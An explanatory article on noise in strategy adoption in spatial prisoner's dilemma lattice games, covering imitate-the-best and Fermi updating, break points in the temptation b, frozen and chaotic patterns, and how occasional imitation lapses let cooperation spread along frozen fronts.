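# Noise in strategy adoption in lattice games: how it affects the spread of strategies and cooperation

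## What is a lattice game, and what counts as noise in copying a strategy?

A lattice game models how behaviour spreads among neighbours. Simulated players on a regular grid each play a simple two-person game with the players next to them, and sometimes a player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's. Noise in strategy adoption is randomness in this copying, so a player may copy a neighbour who is doing worse or fail to copy one who is doing better. These models belong to evolutionary game theory, the branch of game theory in which successful strategies become more common without players reasoning out the best move. The copying represents reproduction to biologists and imitation to social scientists. Statistical physicists also study lattice games because a grid of players in one of two states resembles a model of a magnet, and *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, is a long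 review written with physicists in mind. Most research on lattice games is about how cooperation can last among players who would each earn more by cheating.

### The game

The game is nearly always the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each earn a reward R, and two defectors each earn a punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a dilemma because T > R > P > S. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), students played it for money. Two cooperators earned 0.30 euros each and two defectors 0.10 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned 0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Defecting therefore earned a player 0.10 more whatever the partner did, but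 two defectors each earned only a third of what two cooperators did.

Lattice studies mostly use a simplified prisoner's dilemma that Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced in 1992. Each player earns 1 for mutual cooperation, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. The only parameter is the temptation b, usually between 1 and 2. Cooperating and defecting both earn 0 against a defector, which makes the game a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma, so Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) call it the weak prisoner's dilemma in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*.

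In these models, a strategy is either to always cooperate (C) or to always defect (D). Players do not remember who defected against them and cannot retaliate, so reciprocity and reputation cannot explain any cooperation that lasts.

### The grid and the score

Each player interacts only with its neighbours. Two set-ups are common. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four players to the north, east, south and west, and the Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal neighbours. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) compares the two. Most simulations join opposite edges of the grid so that no player sits at a border.

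A player meets each neighbour once per round, plays the same strategy against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. (In Nowak and May's original model, players also play against themselves, which gives each cooperator an extra 1.) Adding up payoffs gives cooperators a chance. Suppose b = 1.05 and the players stand in a line, with cooperators on the left and defectors on the right. The last cooperator and the first defector each have one cooperating neighbour, so the cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns 1.05. On a square grid with four neighbours each and a straight boundary between the two groups, a cooperator at the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and still earns 1.05. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, give this as the reason why cooperators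 die out on a line and can survive on a plane. The advantage depends on a straight boundary, because a defector who has pushed in among the cooperators and has three of them as neighbours earns 3.15.

Models also differ in when players revise their strategies. Under synchronous updating, all players play, compare earnings, and revise at the same time. Under asynchronous updating, the computer repeatedly picks one player at random and lets it revise while the others keep their strategies. One generation is as many picks as there are players, so each player gets one turn on average. Hauert associates synchronous updating with populations whose generations do not overlap, and asynchronous updating with populations that can reproduce or imitate at any time. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance argued that asynchronous updating is usually more realistic, because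 a whole society seldom revises in unison, and showed that the choice of scheme can change the outcome.

### Two ways to copy

Under the imitate-the-best rule, a player compares its own earnings with those of all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of whoever earned most. Nowak and May used this rule, which Hauert calls "best takes over" and Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, call unconditional imitation. Versions of the rule treat ties differently. Hauert's players keep their current strategy, whereas players in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds Nowak and May's model, choose at random among the top earners. The difference seldom matters, because a cooperator and a defector tie only by coincidence, such as when b = 1.5 and a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns as much as a cooperator with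 three.

With Hauert's tie rule and synchronous updating, nothing is random after the initial state. A player's next move depends only on its own strategy and those of its neighbours and their neighbours, a total of 13 players when each has four neighbours and 25 when each has eight. This determinism can also leave a pattern permanently fixed.

The Fermi rule is looser in two respects. The player draws one neighbour at random instead of surveying them all, and then copies that neighbour with a probability that depends on the gap between their earnings:

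chance of copying = 1 / (1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K))

The Fermi rule is named after the Fermi function in physics, which has the same S-shaped curve. K is the noise level. If the neighbour earned 1 more, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + exp(−1/K)), which is 0.99995 at K = 0.1, 0.92 at K = 0.4 and 0.70 at K = 1.2.

| Noise level | Neighbour earns 1 more | 0.05 more | the same | 1 less |
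|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| K = 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| K = 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Szabó and colleagues ran their square-lattice simulations at these three values of K. The lowest, K = 0.1, is still in use, for example on irregular networks in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026).

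The second column of the table is for a payoff gap of 0.05, the difference between a defector and a cooperator when b = 1.05 and each has one cooperating neighbour. At K = 0.1, a player hardly ever makes the wrong choice when the gap is 1, but its choice is close to random when the gap is 0.05. Whether K is high or low therefore depends on the payoff gaps that occur on the grid, and a K from one game does not carry over to another with larger stakes.

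As K approaches 0, the Fermi rule becomes nearly the same as the rule Szabó and Fáth call "imitate if better", in which a player picks a random neighbour and copies it if it earned more. The only difference is that under the Fermi rule the player also copies an equal earner half the time. Neither rule is the same as imitate-the-best, because the random neighbour may not be the highest earner. When K is very large, the player copies the neighbour with a probability close to one half, whatever the two earned.

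### What K stands for

K can represent several sources of noise. Szolnoki and colleagues mention fluctuating payoffs, errors of decision or perception, emotions, and free will. Szabó and Fáth, writing about a closely related rule, add players who are perfectly rational but have private gains and losses that the modeller cannot see, or who find exact information too expensive to gather. Any of these would weaken the link between earning more and being imitated. Because K covers them all, we cannot tell from a value of K fitted to data which of them caused the noise.

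The formula also makes errors frequent when two payoffs are close and rare when they are far apart. Misreading a neighbour's payoff would plausibly produce this pattern, but acting on a whim probably would not.

Physicists often call K a temperature, and some authors write β for 1/K; Traulsen and colleagues call β the intensity of selection. Hauert and Szabó (2005) explain the limits of the analogy with a magnet in *Game theory and physics*. Neighbouring atoms in a magnet share the energy of the bond between them, so a flip that lowers one atom's energy lowers the total. In a lattice game, a player who turns to defection can gain while the grid as a whole loses. The population therefore does not minimize any overall quantity, and the standard theory of magnets at a given temperature does not simply transfer.

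### Other randomness that goes by the same name

Researchers use "noise" for several things besides K. *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas* (2013) applies the term to errors in observing payoffs. A player with payoff p evaluates it as (1 + μ)p, where μ is the error, and the Fermi rule then uses the distorted payoffs. Like K, this error makes the comparison of payoffs imprecise.

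In the model of Roca and colleagues, players compare payoffs exactly but are sometimes lazy. They usually imitate the best, but with probability ρ they use a cruder method, the replicator rule. The player draws one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Players never copy a worse earner. Roca and colleagues distinguish this lapse from a mutation because it lasts for only one revision, whereas a player would keep a mutation until the next one occurred.

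In random switching, by contrast, a player takes up C or D by chance, whatever its neighbours do or earn. Biologists call this mutation, economists call it experimentation, and Traulsen and colleagues also call it exploration. The textbook chapter *Robustness and fragility* adds this kind of "noise" to Nowak and May's model, but the Fermi rule does not include it. Szabó and Fáth call imitation non-innovative because it cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is playing. If the last cooperator on a Fermi-rule grid switches to D, the grid stays all-D forever at any K, whereas even rare random switching eventually produces a new cooperator.

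Random switching can also favor one strategy. In 1996, Mukherji and colleagues proposed several kinds of error that *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* sets as exercises. In one, players have a small probability of choosing between C and D at random, with equal chances. In another, cooperators defect with a small probability but defectors never cooperate by mistake, so the errors produce only defectors.

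Payoffs can be random even when players copy strategies with very little error. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations by Matjaž Perc, who kept the copying noise K very low and added a random amount between −σ and σ to the payoffs. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), the reward for mutual cooperation may differ from one day to the next. If each player's payoffs fluctuate independently and nobody remembers past rounds, random payoffs are hard to tell from misjudged ones, because earnings matter only at the moment of comparison. The two differ when a fluctuation affects everyone at once, as a bad harvest would.

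The last source of noise is timing. Asynchronous updating picks players in random order, so it involves chance even if every player then imitates the best without error. Szabó and Fáth describe a rule that covers the range between synchronous and asynchronous updating. In each round, every player applies the strategy rule with probability μ (unrelated to the observation error above) and otherwise keeps its current strategy. Updating is synchronous at μ = 1 and approaches one player at a time as μ approaches 0. Mukherji and colleagues also included timing errors, by having players occasionally fail to revise their strategies.

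### How a strategy travels

Players in a lattice game send no messages and know only their neighbours' strategies and earnings, so information spreads only when one player copies a neighbour's strategy. Hauert notes that "information i.e. a strategy" needs at least N/2 generations to cross a square lattice of N by N players. Hauert and Szabó liken the process to the spread of an infectious disease. A player can adopt a strategy only from a neighbour who has it, so all change happens along the borders between strategies, and a player surrounded by players who share its strategy has nothing new to copy.

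Without the grid there would be little to ask. Suppose everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, a share ρ of the population cooperates, and each player has z partners. A cooperator then earns U_C = zρ on average and a defector U_D = zρb. Szabó and colleagues work out what the Fermi rule does to ρ over time:

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh((U_D − U_C) / 2K)

Defectors earn more at every ρ, so the tanh term is positive and cooperators decline at any noise level. More noise slows the decline. With b = 1.05, four partners and half the population cooperating, the term falls from 0.46 at K = 0.1 to 0.12 at K = 0.4 and 0.04 at K = 1.2. On a grid, the front between two strategies can move either way or stop, and a strategy that earns well where it is may never reach players a few steps away. Whether a strategy spreads therefore has to be worked out for each game, grid and copying rule.

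If fronts stop, the final share of cooperators depends on where cooperators started, so a figure like "30% cooperate" reflects the random starting arrangement as much as the game. Hauert guarded against this by running every setting from both 20% and 80% cooperators. Under the Fermi rule, a finite grid must in principle end up all-C or all-D, states that copying alone cannot leave. But the time this takes grows so quickly with grid size that on the grids Szabó and colleagues used, from 400 by 400 to 2,000 by 2,000 players, a mixture can hold steady throughout any practical simulation. They measured the share of cooperators in that steady mixture and found that it was the same whatever the starting state.

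## What happens when everyone copies the best neighbour without error?

Nowak and May published their lattice game in 1992 and analysed it at greater length in 1993. It combines the imitate-the-best rule with synchronous updating, so only the starting arrangement is left to chance. Such a system is called a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change at the same moment by the same fixed rule, which depends only on nearby cells. Researchers still use imitate-the-best as a baseline. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) simulates an institution that pays cooperators on a four-neighbour grid. Its standard process is error-free copying of the best neighbour, and it adds the Fermi rule as a check.

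The numbers below are for eight neighbours and, unless stated otherwise, leave out the game against oneself. Nowak (2006) analyses this version in detail in *Evolutionary Dynamics*.

### Break points

A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nb. The rule uses these payoffs only to find the highest, so b matters only through how it ranks them. The ranking changes when a multiple of b equals a whole number, for example when 5b = 7. Szabó and Fáth call these values of b break points. Ten of them lie between 1 and 2: 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4.

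Changing b between two adjacent break points has no effect. Two runs from the same starting grid at b = 1.41 and b = 1.49 are identical in every round, while a run at b = 1.39 can develop quite differently. Cooperation therefore changes in steps as b rises smoothly. The steps are wider with four neighbours. *On Evolutionary Spatial Heterogeneous Games* (2007) gives four ranges of b, with limits at 4/3, 3/2 and 2, and a different final share of cooperators in each.

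Exactly at a break point, a cooperator and a defector can tie, and the outcome may then depend on how the model settles ties. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez reported an anomaly of this kind at b = 1.4, and *Robustness and fragility* includes an exercise comparing runs at 1.3999, 1.4 and 1.4001.

### A straight front

Suppose a straight boundary separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors. A cooperator in the front row has two cooperating neighbours beside it and three behind it, so it earns 5. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. Cooperators further back earn 8, and defectors further back earn nothing.

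| Row | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperators, second row | 8 |
| Cooperators, front row | 5 |
| Defectors, front row | 3b |
| Defectors, second row | 0 |

A front-row defector and the defectors beside it each earn 3b, while the cooperators opposite each earn 5. If b is below 5/3, the cooperators earn more, so the defector copies them and becomes a cooperator. Every other defector in its row does the same simultaneously, so the front advances by one row per generation and stays straight.

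If b is above 5/3, the front-row defectors keep their strategy. The front-row cooperators now earn less than the defectors facing them, but each also has three cooperating neighbours in the second row who earn 8, and it copies them. Cooperators start to give way only when the defectors' payoff of 3b exceeds 8, which requires b above 8/3, outside the usual range. A straight front therefore does not move when b is between 5/3 and 8/3.

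The stalemate depends on every player copying its highest-earning neighbour every time. If a front-row cooperator copied the defector opposite by mistake, it would dent the front and change the payoffs nearby.

If players also play against themselves, each cooperator earns an extra 1, which moves these limits. The front-row comparison becomes 6 against 3b, so cooperators advance up to b = 2. This matters for Nowak and May's best-known result, in which about 32% of players go on cooperating. *Robustness and fragility* reproduces it at b = 1.85, where a front-row defector earns 5.55, less than the 6 a cooperator earns with the game against oneself but more than the 5 it earns without it. When the same simulation leaves out that game, cooperation cannot spread, though a few clusters may survive if nearly everyone cooperates at the start.

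### One defector among cooperators

A single defector on a lattice of cooperators has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8b. Its neighbours earn 7 each, and the cooperators behind them earn 8. Since 8b is more than 8 for any b above 1, all eight neighbours copy the defector, forming a 3 by 3 block of defectors after one generation.

The new defectors now spoil each other's earnings. The one in the middle has no cooperators left to exploit and earns 0. A defector in the middle of a side has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, and one at a corner has five and earns 5b. What happens next depends on how 5b compares with the cooperators nearby:

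- If b is below 6/5, all eight outer defectors have a cooperating neighbour who earns more than any defector in reach, and they switch back. Only the original defector remains. It then grows to nine again, and the block blinks between one and nine for ever.
- If b is between 6/5 and 7/5, only the corners switch back at first, because a corner defector has a cooperating neighbour who earns 7. This leaves a cross of five defectors, which shrinks to one in the next generation. The cycle takes three generations.
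- If b is between 7/5 and 8/5, the corner defectors earn more than 7 and stay. The surrounding cooperators also stay, since each has a neighbour who earns 8. The block of nine is permanent.
- If b is above 8/5, a corner defector earns more than 8, which is the most any cooperator can earn. The block grows to 25 and continues to expand.

For b up to 7/5, a defector can score higher than all of its neighbours and still fail to spread, because the neighbours who copy it leave each defector with fewer cooperators to exploit.

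### Frozen and blinking patterns

When the temptation to defect, b, is below 8/5, cooperators gain ground along straight fronts and isolated defectors cannot spread beyond a small block, but cooperation still does not take over the whole grid. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, ran the model 1,000 times for each value of b on a 100 by 100 grid, with cooperators and defectors equally likely at the start. At low temptation, about 94% of players ended up cooperating, and most of the remaining defectors stood in thin lines between the cooperating regions.

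The payoffs at the front explain why lines of defectors persist. When b = 1.2, two straight fronts of cooperators closing in on a strip of defectors each take one row per generation. A strip four rows wide disappears in two generations, but a strip five rows wide shrinks to a single row and stays there. Each defector in that row has six cooperating neighbours and earns 7.2, while the cooperators beside it earn 5, so it does not switch. Those cooperators do not switch either, because the cooperators behind them earn 8. One extra row of defectors, perhaps an accident of the starting arrangement, can therefore keep two regions of cooperators from ever merging.

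When b is above 4/3, a defector in a line one row wide earns more than 8, so the cooperators on either side copy it and the line becomes three rows wide. Defectors in the outer rows then earn only 3b and switch back. In Nowak's simulation at b = 1.35, the defectors form a network of lines that alternate between one and three rows wide. At b = 1.10 the lines don't change. At b = 1.15 only their ends flicker, because the last defector in a line has seven cooperating neighbours and so earns 7b, which exceeds 8 when b is above 8/7.

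A pattern is frozen when no player switches any more, and blinking when some players keep switching in a short cycle that never spreads. Szabó and Fáth treat the two together. In both, the share of cooperators no longer drifts, and the position of each strategy depends on the starting grid.

Above b = 5/3, the small groups that survive are cooperators. In a 3 by 3 block of cooperators among defectors, the middle one earns 8 and is a neighbour of the other eight. The best-placed defector outside the block earns 3b, which is less than 8 when b is below 8/3. The outer cooperators therefore all copy the middle one, and the block persists without growing. Any larger rectangle persists for the same reason. A block of four does not, because each member earns only 3, and a defector beside the block earns more than that when b is above 3/2.

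Shapes other than rectangles fail because they have inward corners. A defector in the inward corner of an L-shaped group has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b, which is more than 8 at these temptations, so the cooperators around it copy it. Segovia-Martin used a computer to classify every surviving cluster by shape, and above b = 5/3 all of them were full rectangles with sides of at least three.

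### When the result follows the start

When the grid settles into a frozen or blinking pattern, the final share of cooperators depends on the starting grid as well as on b. Szabó and Fáth show this with simulations on a million sites, using different initial shares of cooperators and running each setting ten times. At b = 1.35, the grid settled into a blinking pattern and the final share of cooperators changed with the initial share. At b = 1.65, the final share hardly depended on the initial share, except when there were very few cooperators at the start.

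Two payoff comparisons explain the difference. Cooperators gain along straight fronts if 5 > 3b, that is, b < 5/3. Defectors gain at corners that stick out into a region of cooperators if 5b > 8, that is, b > 8/5. Both conditions hold only when b is between 8/5 and 5/3.

| Range of b | Large groups of defectors | Large groups of cooperators | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8/5 | cannot keep growing | keep growing | mostly cooperators, with frozen or blinking defectors |
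| 8/5 to 5/3 | grow at corners | grow along straight fronts | always changing, about 30% cooperators |
| 5/3 to 2 | keep growing | cannot grow | mostly defectors, with a few frozen rectangles |

Outside this range, only one strategy can keep expanding. It spreads until it meets an obstacle it cannot remove, such as a line of defectors or a rectangle of cooperators, and then the process stops. These obstacles are present from early on, so the final pattern partly reflects the initial one.

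Inside the range, the two strategies keep gaining and losing ground. A block of defectors expands at its corners, which makes its boundary jagged, while cooperators advance wherever the boundary is straight. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide, break up and form again. In time both strategies pass over nearly every part of the grid, which removes the traces of the starting arrangement. Nowak found that most starting grids converge to about 30% cooperators, and he found the same share inside the symmetrical pattern that grows from a single defector. For the version in which players also play against themselves, where the range is 9/5 to 2, he and May used the geometry of that pattern to calculate a share of 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. This share also fits random starts, but they did not know why.

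Even this regime must eventually end, because a finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, and a deterministic rule will at some point return to an earlier one and repeat the same sequence from then on. Nowak notes that this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

The average share of cooperators is steady, but which players cooperate depends on small differences at the start. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, compared two copies of a grid that differ slightly at the start. The Hamming distance, the share of sites at which the two copies differ, stays high in the ranges where Nowak and May saw chaos and vanishes elsewhere. In those ranges, changing a few players therefore changes which players cooperate later across the grid, but leaves the number of cooperators about the same. Simulations in *Dynamic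 fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) suggest that the boundaries between clusters are so irregular that they fill the plane as the grid grows, so a large part of the population stands at a border, where switching is possible.

The four-neighbour grid also has a moving range, between 4/3 and 3/2. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the limits of the different patterns and found large, stable regions of cooperators at b below 4/3. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, tested most directly whether the starting state matters here. He varied two payoffs instead of one and began with 20%, 50% or 80% cooperators. The initial share strongly affected whether a small difference between two copies of a grid grew in the first step, but not whether the copies remained different in the long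 run. The same three payoff ties bounded the region of lasting chaos for all three initial shares, and in the simplified game they give the limits 4/3 (where 3b = 4) and 3/2 (where 2b = 3).

Aydogmus also found that early disorder does not reliably predict the end state. Over large parts of the range he mapped, small differences spread at first and then died out as the grid settled into stable regions. With 20% cooperators at the start, there were also payoffs at which very small differences shrank but larger ones lasted. In his explanation, the grid recovers from a tiny disturbance, but a large enough one can push it into self-sustaining disorder.

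The moving balance also takes time to develop. Segovia-Martin stopped each run after 99 generations, and at b = 1.65 the average share of cooperators was 21%, below Nowak's 30%. Dozens of clusters were still growing then. The share of cooperators in a short run in this range therefore depends on how far the clusters have spread as well as on the level where the share will settle. On a larger grid with fewer clusters, the gap would take longer to close.

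All of this assumes that everyone revises their strategy at the same time. If players revise one at a time, straight fronts become ragged and the results change, which was the core of Huberman and Glance's objection to the model.

### Why a start with few cooperators gives scattered results

In Szabó and Fáth's simulations, the ten repeated runs agreed closely when many players cooperated at the start and differed widely when few did. Cooperation spreads only from compact groups of cooperators, and the number of these groups in a random grid falls much faster than the number of cooperators. With few initial cooperators, even a grid of a million players had too few compact groups to average out chance.

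A single cooperator among defectors earns nothing and disappears in one step. According to Nowak, a square of four can grow if b is below 3/2. Between 3/2 and 5/3 it takes something larger, such as a rectangle of six or a square of nine. If each player cooperates at the start with probability ρ, the chance that four given players all cooperate is ρ⁴, and for nine players it is ρ⁹. On a grid of a million this gives the following expected numbers of groups:

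| Cooperators at the start | Squares of 4 | Rectangles of 6 | Squares of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62,500 | 31,250 | 1,953 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 128 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.03 | practically none |

The counts are only a guide, since other shapes can grow too and some of these groups will have neighbours that stop them growing. At b = 1.65 and 10% cooperators, a grid would contain two rectangles of six on average, but about one grid in seven would contain none. A grid with one viable group can eventually reach the usual 30% cooperators, while a grid without any goes to zero, so the outcome depends partly on chance. At b = 1.35, chance would play the same role at a lower initial share, because squares of four are enough.

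Even when extinction is not a risk, the positions of a few groups strongly affect the outcome in the frozen range. Lines of defectors form where growing regions meet, so six regions leave a different network of lines and a different number of defectors than sixty regions do.

A large initial share of cooperators does not guarantee survival at high temptation either. Segovia-Martin's grids had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators, so each grid started with about 20 three-by-three squares of cooperators. At b just above 5/3, only about 2 players in 10,000 were cooperating at the end, on average. A surviving rectangle has at least nine members, so at least three grids in four must have ended with no cooperators. The squares were destroyed because there were other cooperators nearby. A defector at the side of a square earns 3b from it, and two stray cooperators among the defector's other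 neighbours raise this to 5b, which is more than the middle of the square earns. The players on that edge then copy the defector. The square has usually disappeared by the time the strays die out.

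## How does noise get a stalled strategy moving?

A front that has frozen under the imitate-the-best rule can move again if one player along it copies someone other than its highest-earning neighbour, because the switch changes the earnings of that player and its neighbours. The new earnings can favour either the stalled strategy or its rival, so the payoffs have to be worked out for each configuration.

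### A lapse on a frozen front

The clearest example is the mixed rule of Roca and colleagues, in which players imitate the best with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise use the cruder replicator rule. Each player on the grid has eight neighbours, and the game is harsher than the simplified one. A defector earns 1.1 against a cooperator (T = 1.1), and a cooperator loses 0.7 for every defector it meets (S = −0.7).

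The population ends in full defection both at ρ = 0, where everyone always imitates the best, and at ρ = 1, where everyone uses the replicator rule. Over a wide range of ρ in between, almost everyone ends up cooperating. Roca and colleagues averaged the last 1,000 generations over 100 runs. Each run lasted 10,000 generations and started with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators placed at random.

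On a straight front, a front-row cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 − 2.1 = 2.9. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.3. In the simplified game, the same comparison was between 5 and 3b, and the front is frozen here as it was there when b was above 5/3.

The replicator rule can break this stalemate. The probability of copying a better-paid neighbour is the payoff gap divided by a constant. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, give the constant, which is 14.4 for this game and is the largest gap that can occur. A front-row cooperator who draws a defector opposite therefore copies it with probability 0.4/14.4, or about 0.03. If it does, there is a dent in the front, and the payoffs around it change:

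| Player | Straight front | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The player who switches to defection | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| The two cooperators beside it | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| The three cooperators behind it | 8 | 6.3 |
| The three defectors opposite | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The dent usually lasts one generation. The new defector earns 5.5, but the cooperators behind it earn 6.3, so it switches back as soon as it imitates its highest-earning neighbor.

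For that one generation, however, the defectors opposite are poorer, because they have lost a cooperator to exploit. Two of them also touch a front-row cooperator who is not next to the dent and still earns 2.9. On the straight front, no defector had a cooperator neighbor earning more than itself, so the replicator rule could not turn any defector into a cooperator. Now a defector earning 2.2 may pick the cooperator earning 2.9 and copy it.

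If that happens, one cooperator stands a row ahead of the others. The defector next to it in that row now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. The cooperator facing that defector has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6 − 1.4 = 4.6, so a defector that imitates the best becomes a cooperator. The next defector along the row then faces the same comparison and switches too. If everyone involved imitates the best, the row fills by one player per generation in each direction, and the front moves forward.

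The front advances because a cooperator defects by mistake, which lowers the payoffs of nearby defectors. A second mistake turns one of those defectors into a cooperator, and error-free imitation then spreads cooperation. The payoff margin is small, and in general the cascade runs if 6 + 2S > 4T, or equivalently 2T − S < 3.

### How long the wait is

A straight front becomes unstable only when two uses of the replicator rule occur in quick succession. Roca and colleagues found that these instabilities therefore occur at a rate proportional to ρ², so the waiting time grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.

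Based on the payoffs above, a front-row cooperator creates a dent with a probability of roughly 0.01ρ per generation, and a dent leads to an advanced cooperator with a probability of roughly 0.012ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a straight front 100 players long would start a cascade about once in 8,000 generations. That is too slow to explain near-full cooperation in runs of 10,000 generations.

Cascades start faster at corners. Roca and colleagues saw them start there too, and the same arithmetic suggests why. A defector facing the corner of a rectangle of cooperators touches only two of them, so it earns 2.2 without any dent. One of its neighbors is a cooperator earning 2.9, so a single use of the replicator rule is enough to start a cascade along that side. A rectangle has eight such defectors, two at each corner. At ρ = 0.1, one of the eight would start a cascade about once in 200 generations. At small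 ρ, most cascades probably start at corners.

Cascades also need a surviving cluster of cooperators to start from. Larger grids are more likely to contain one, so the result depends on population size when ρ is near 0. Roca and colleagues compared grids of 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 players. The two larger grids gave nearly identical results, and all three gave very similar results for ρ above 0.2.

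### Why the replicator rule fails by itself

At ρ = 1 no player looks for its best neighbour, so dents close slowly. The defector in a dent has to draw one of the three cooperators behind it and then copy it across a payoff gap of only 0.8, which happens with a probability of about 0.02 per generation. The cooperators on either side earn 1.2 and are surrounded by defectors with higher payoffs. The chance that one of these cooperators switches is about 0.15, seven times as high, so dents widen and the front gives way.

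The replicator rule therefore roughens fronts slowly, while imitate-the-best quickly smooths them again or turns the roughness into an advance. Roca and colleagues compare this to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player comes out ahead by alternating between two losing games.

They expect similar results from any local imitation rule that disturbs fronts and works more slowly than imitate-the-best. Copying a random neighbour, whatever it earned, also had this effect, but only when ρ was very small. A front-row cooperator using that rule defects with probability 3/8, about 36 times as often as under the replicator rule, so at larger ρ dents form in the front faster than they are repaired.

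The effect also depends on how the noise enters the rule. Roca and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May in which players chose which neighbour to imitate with probabilities weighted by payoff. Cooperation fell steadily as the rule moved away from imitating the best. This is probably because weighting makes every choice slightly random, whereas the mixed rule leaves most choices exact.

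### Where lapses help and where they hurt

Without noise, a front is frozen when T − S is above 5/3, but a little noise can still move it by starting a cascade if 2T − S is below 3. At T = 1.1, cooperators advance without noise if S is above −0.57, and with a little noise if S is above −0.8. In the game with S = −0.7, they therefore need noise to advance.

There is also a limit on T. When a dent and an advanced cooperator are next to each other, the defector in the dent has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6T. If T is above 4/3, this is more than 8, the most a cooperator can earn. The cooperators behind the dent then copy the defector, so the irregularity lets defectors advance.

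Together, these limits mean that T must be below 4/3 and S below −1/3 for the cascade to spread cooperation where it would otherwise stall. In the simplified game, S is 0, and a straight front of cooperators advances without noise up to b = 5/3. The cascade doesn't help this front, and above b = 4/3 irregularities can harm it. The result at T = 1.1 and S = −0.7 therefore applies to games in which a cooperator gets a negative payoff from meeting a defector. Averaged over all the prisoner's dilemmas that Roca and colleagues simulated, cooperation still peaked at an intermediate ρ when players updated synchronously, but had a broad plateau when they updated asynchronously.

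Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2012), in *Social and strategic imitation*, also combined imitate-the-best with random copying, this time in a coordination game, where two players earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they do not. On one- and two-dimensional lattices, players who only imitated the best froze into domains with different choices. Adding any amount of random copying led all players to the same choice.

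Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) found a smaller gain in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, they placed 3,000 players on random networks instead of lattices, with T = 1.4 and a small payoff for mutual defection. When that payoff was 0.05, a little random copying raised cooperation slightly, and more drove it towards zero. They call random copying interfacial noise because it has no effect on a player whose neighbours all share its strategy. Random switching, by contrast, can put a defector in the middle of a cluster of cooperators.

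### A step in a front

The Fermi rule lacks the exact imitation that the cascade depends on, but noise can still help cooperators by changing which payoff differences matter. A small calculation for the simplified game with b = 1.03 on the four-neighbour lattice shows how.

A straight front is no obstacle here, because a defector who earns 1.03 and draws the cooperator opposite, who earns 3, nearly always copies it. The difficulty comes afterwards, when cooperators hold part of a new row and have to fill in the rest. The place where their part of the row ends is a step. With the payoffs written in, it looks like this:

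```
D 1.03   D 1.03   D 0      D 0
C 3      C 2      D 2.06   D 1.03
C 4      C 4      C 3      C 3
```

The step is between the second and third players of the middle row. The defector at the step earns 2.06 and has two cooperating neighbors, which earn 3 and 2. If it copies either, the step advances. The cooperator at the step earns 2 and has two defecting neighbors, which earn 2.06 and 1.03. If it copies either, the step retreats.

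Each of these players draws a given neighbour with probability one quarter. Leaving out that common factor, the balance is the sum of the two copying probabilities that move the step forward minus the sum of the two that move it back:

| K | Defector copies the 3 | Defector copies the 2 | Cooperator copies the 2.06 | Cooperator copies the 1.03 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0000 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.0000 | 0.005 |
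| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.991 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.913 | 0.463 | 0.537 | 0.081 | 0.76 |
| 1.2 | 0.686 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.308 | 0.35 |

For any K, the balance is

1/(1 + exp(−0.94/K)) − 1/(1 + exp(0.97/K)) − tanh(0.03/K)

It peaks at about 0.84, near K = 0.23, and goes to 0 as K approaches 0 or becomes very large.

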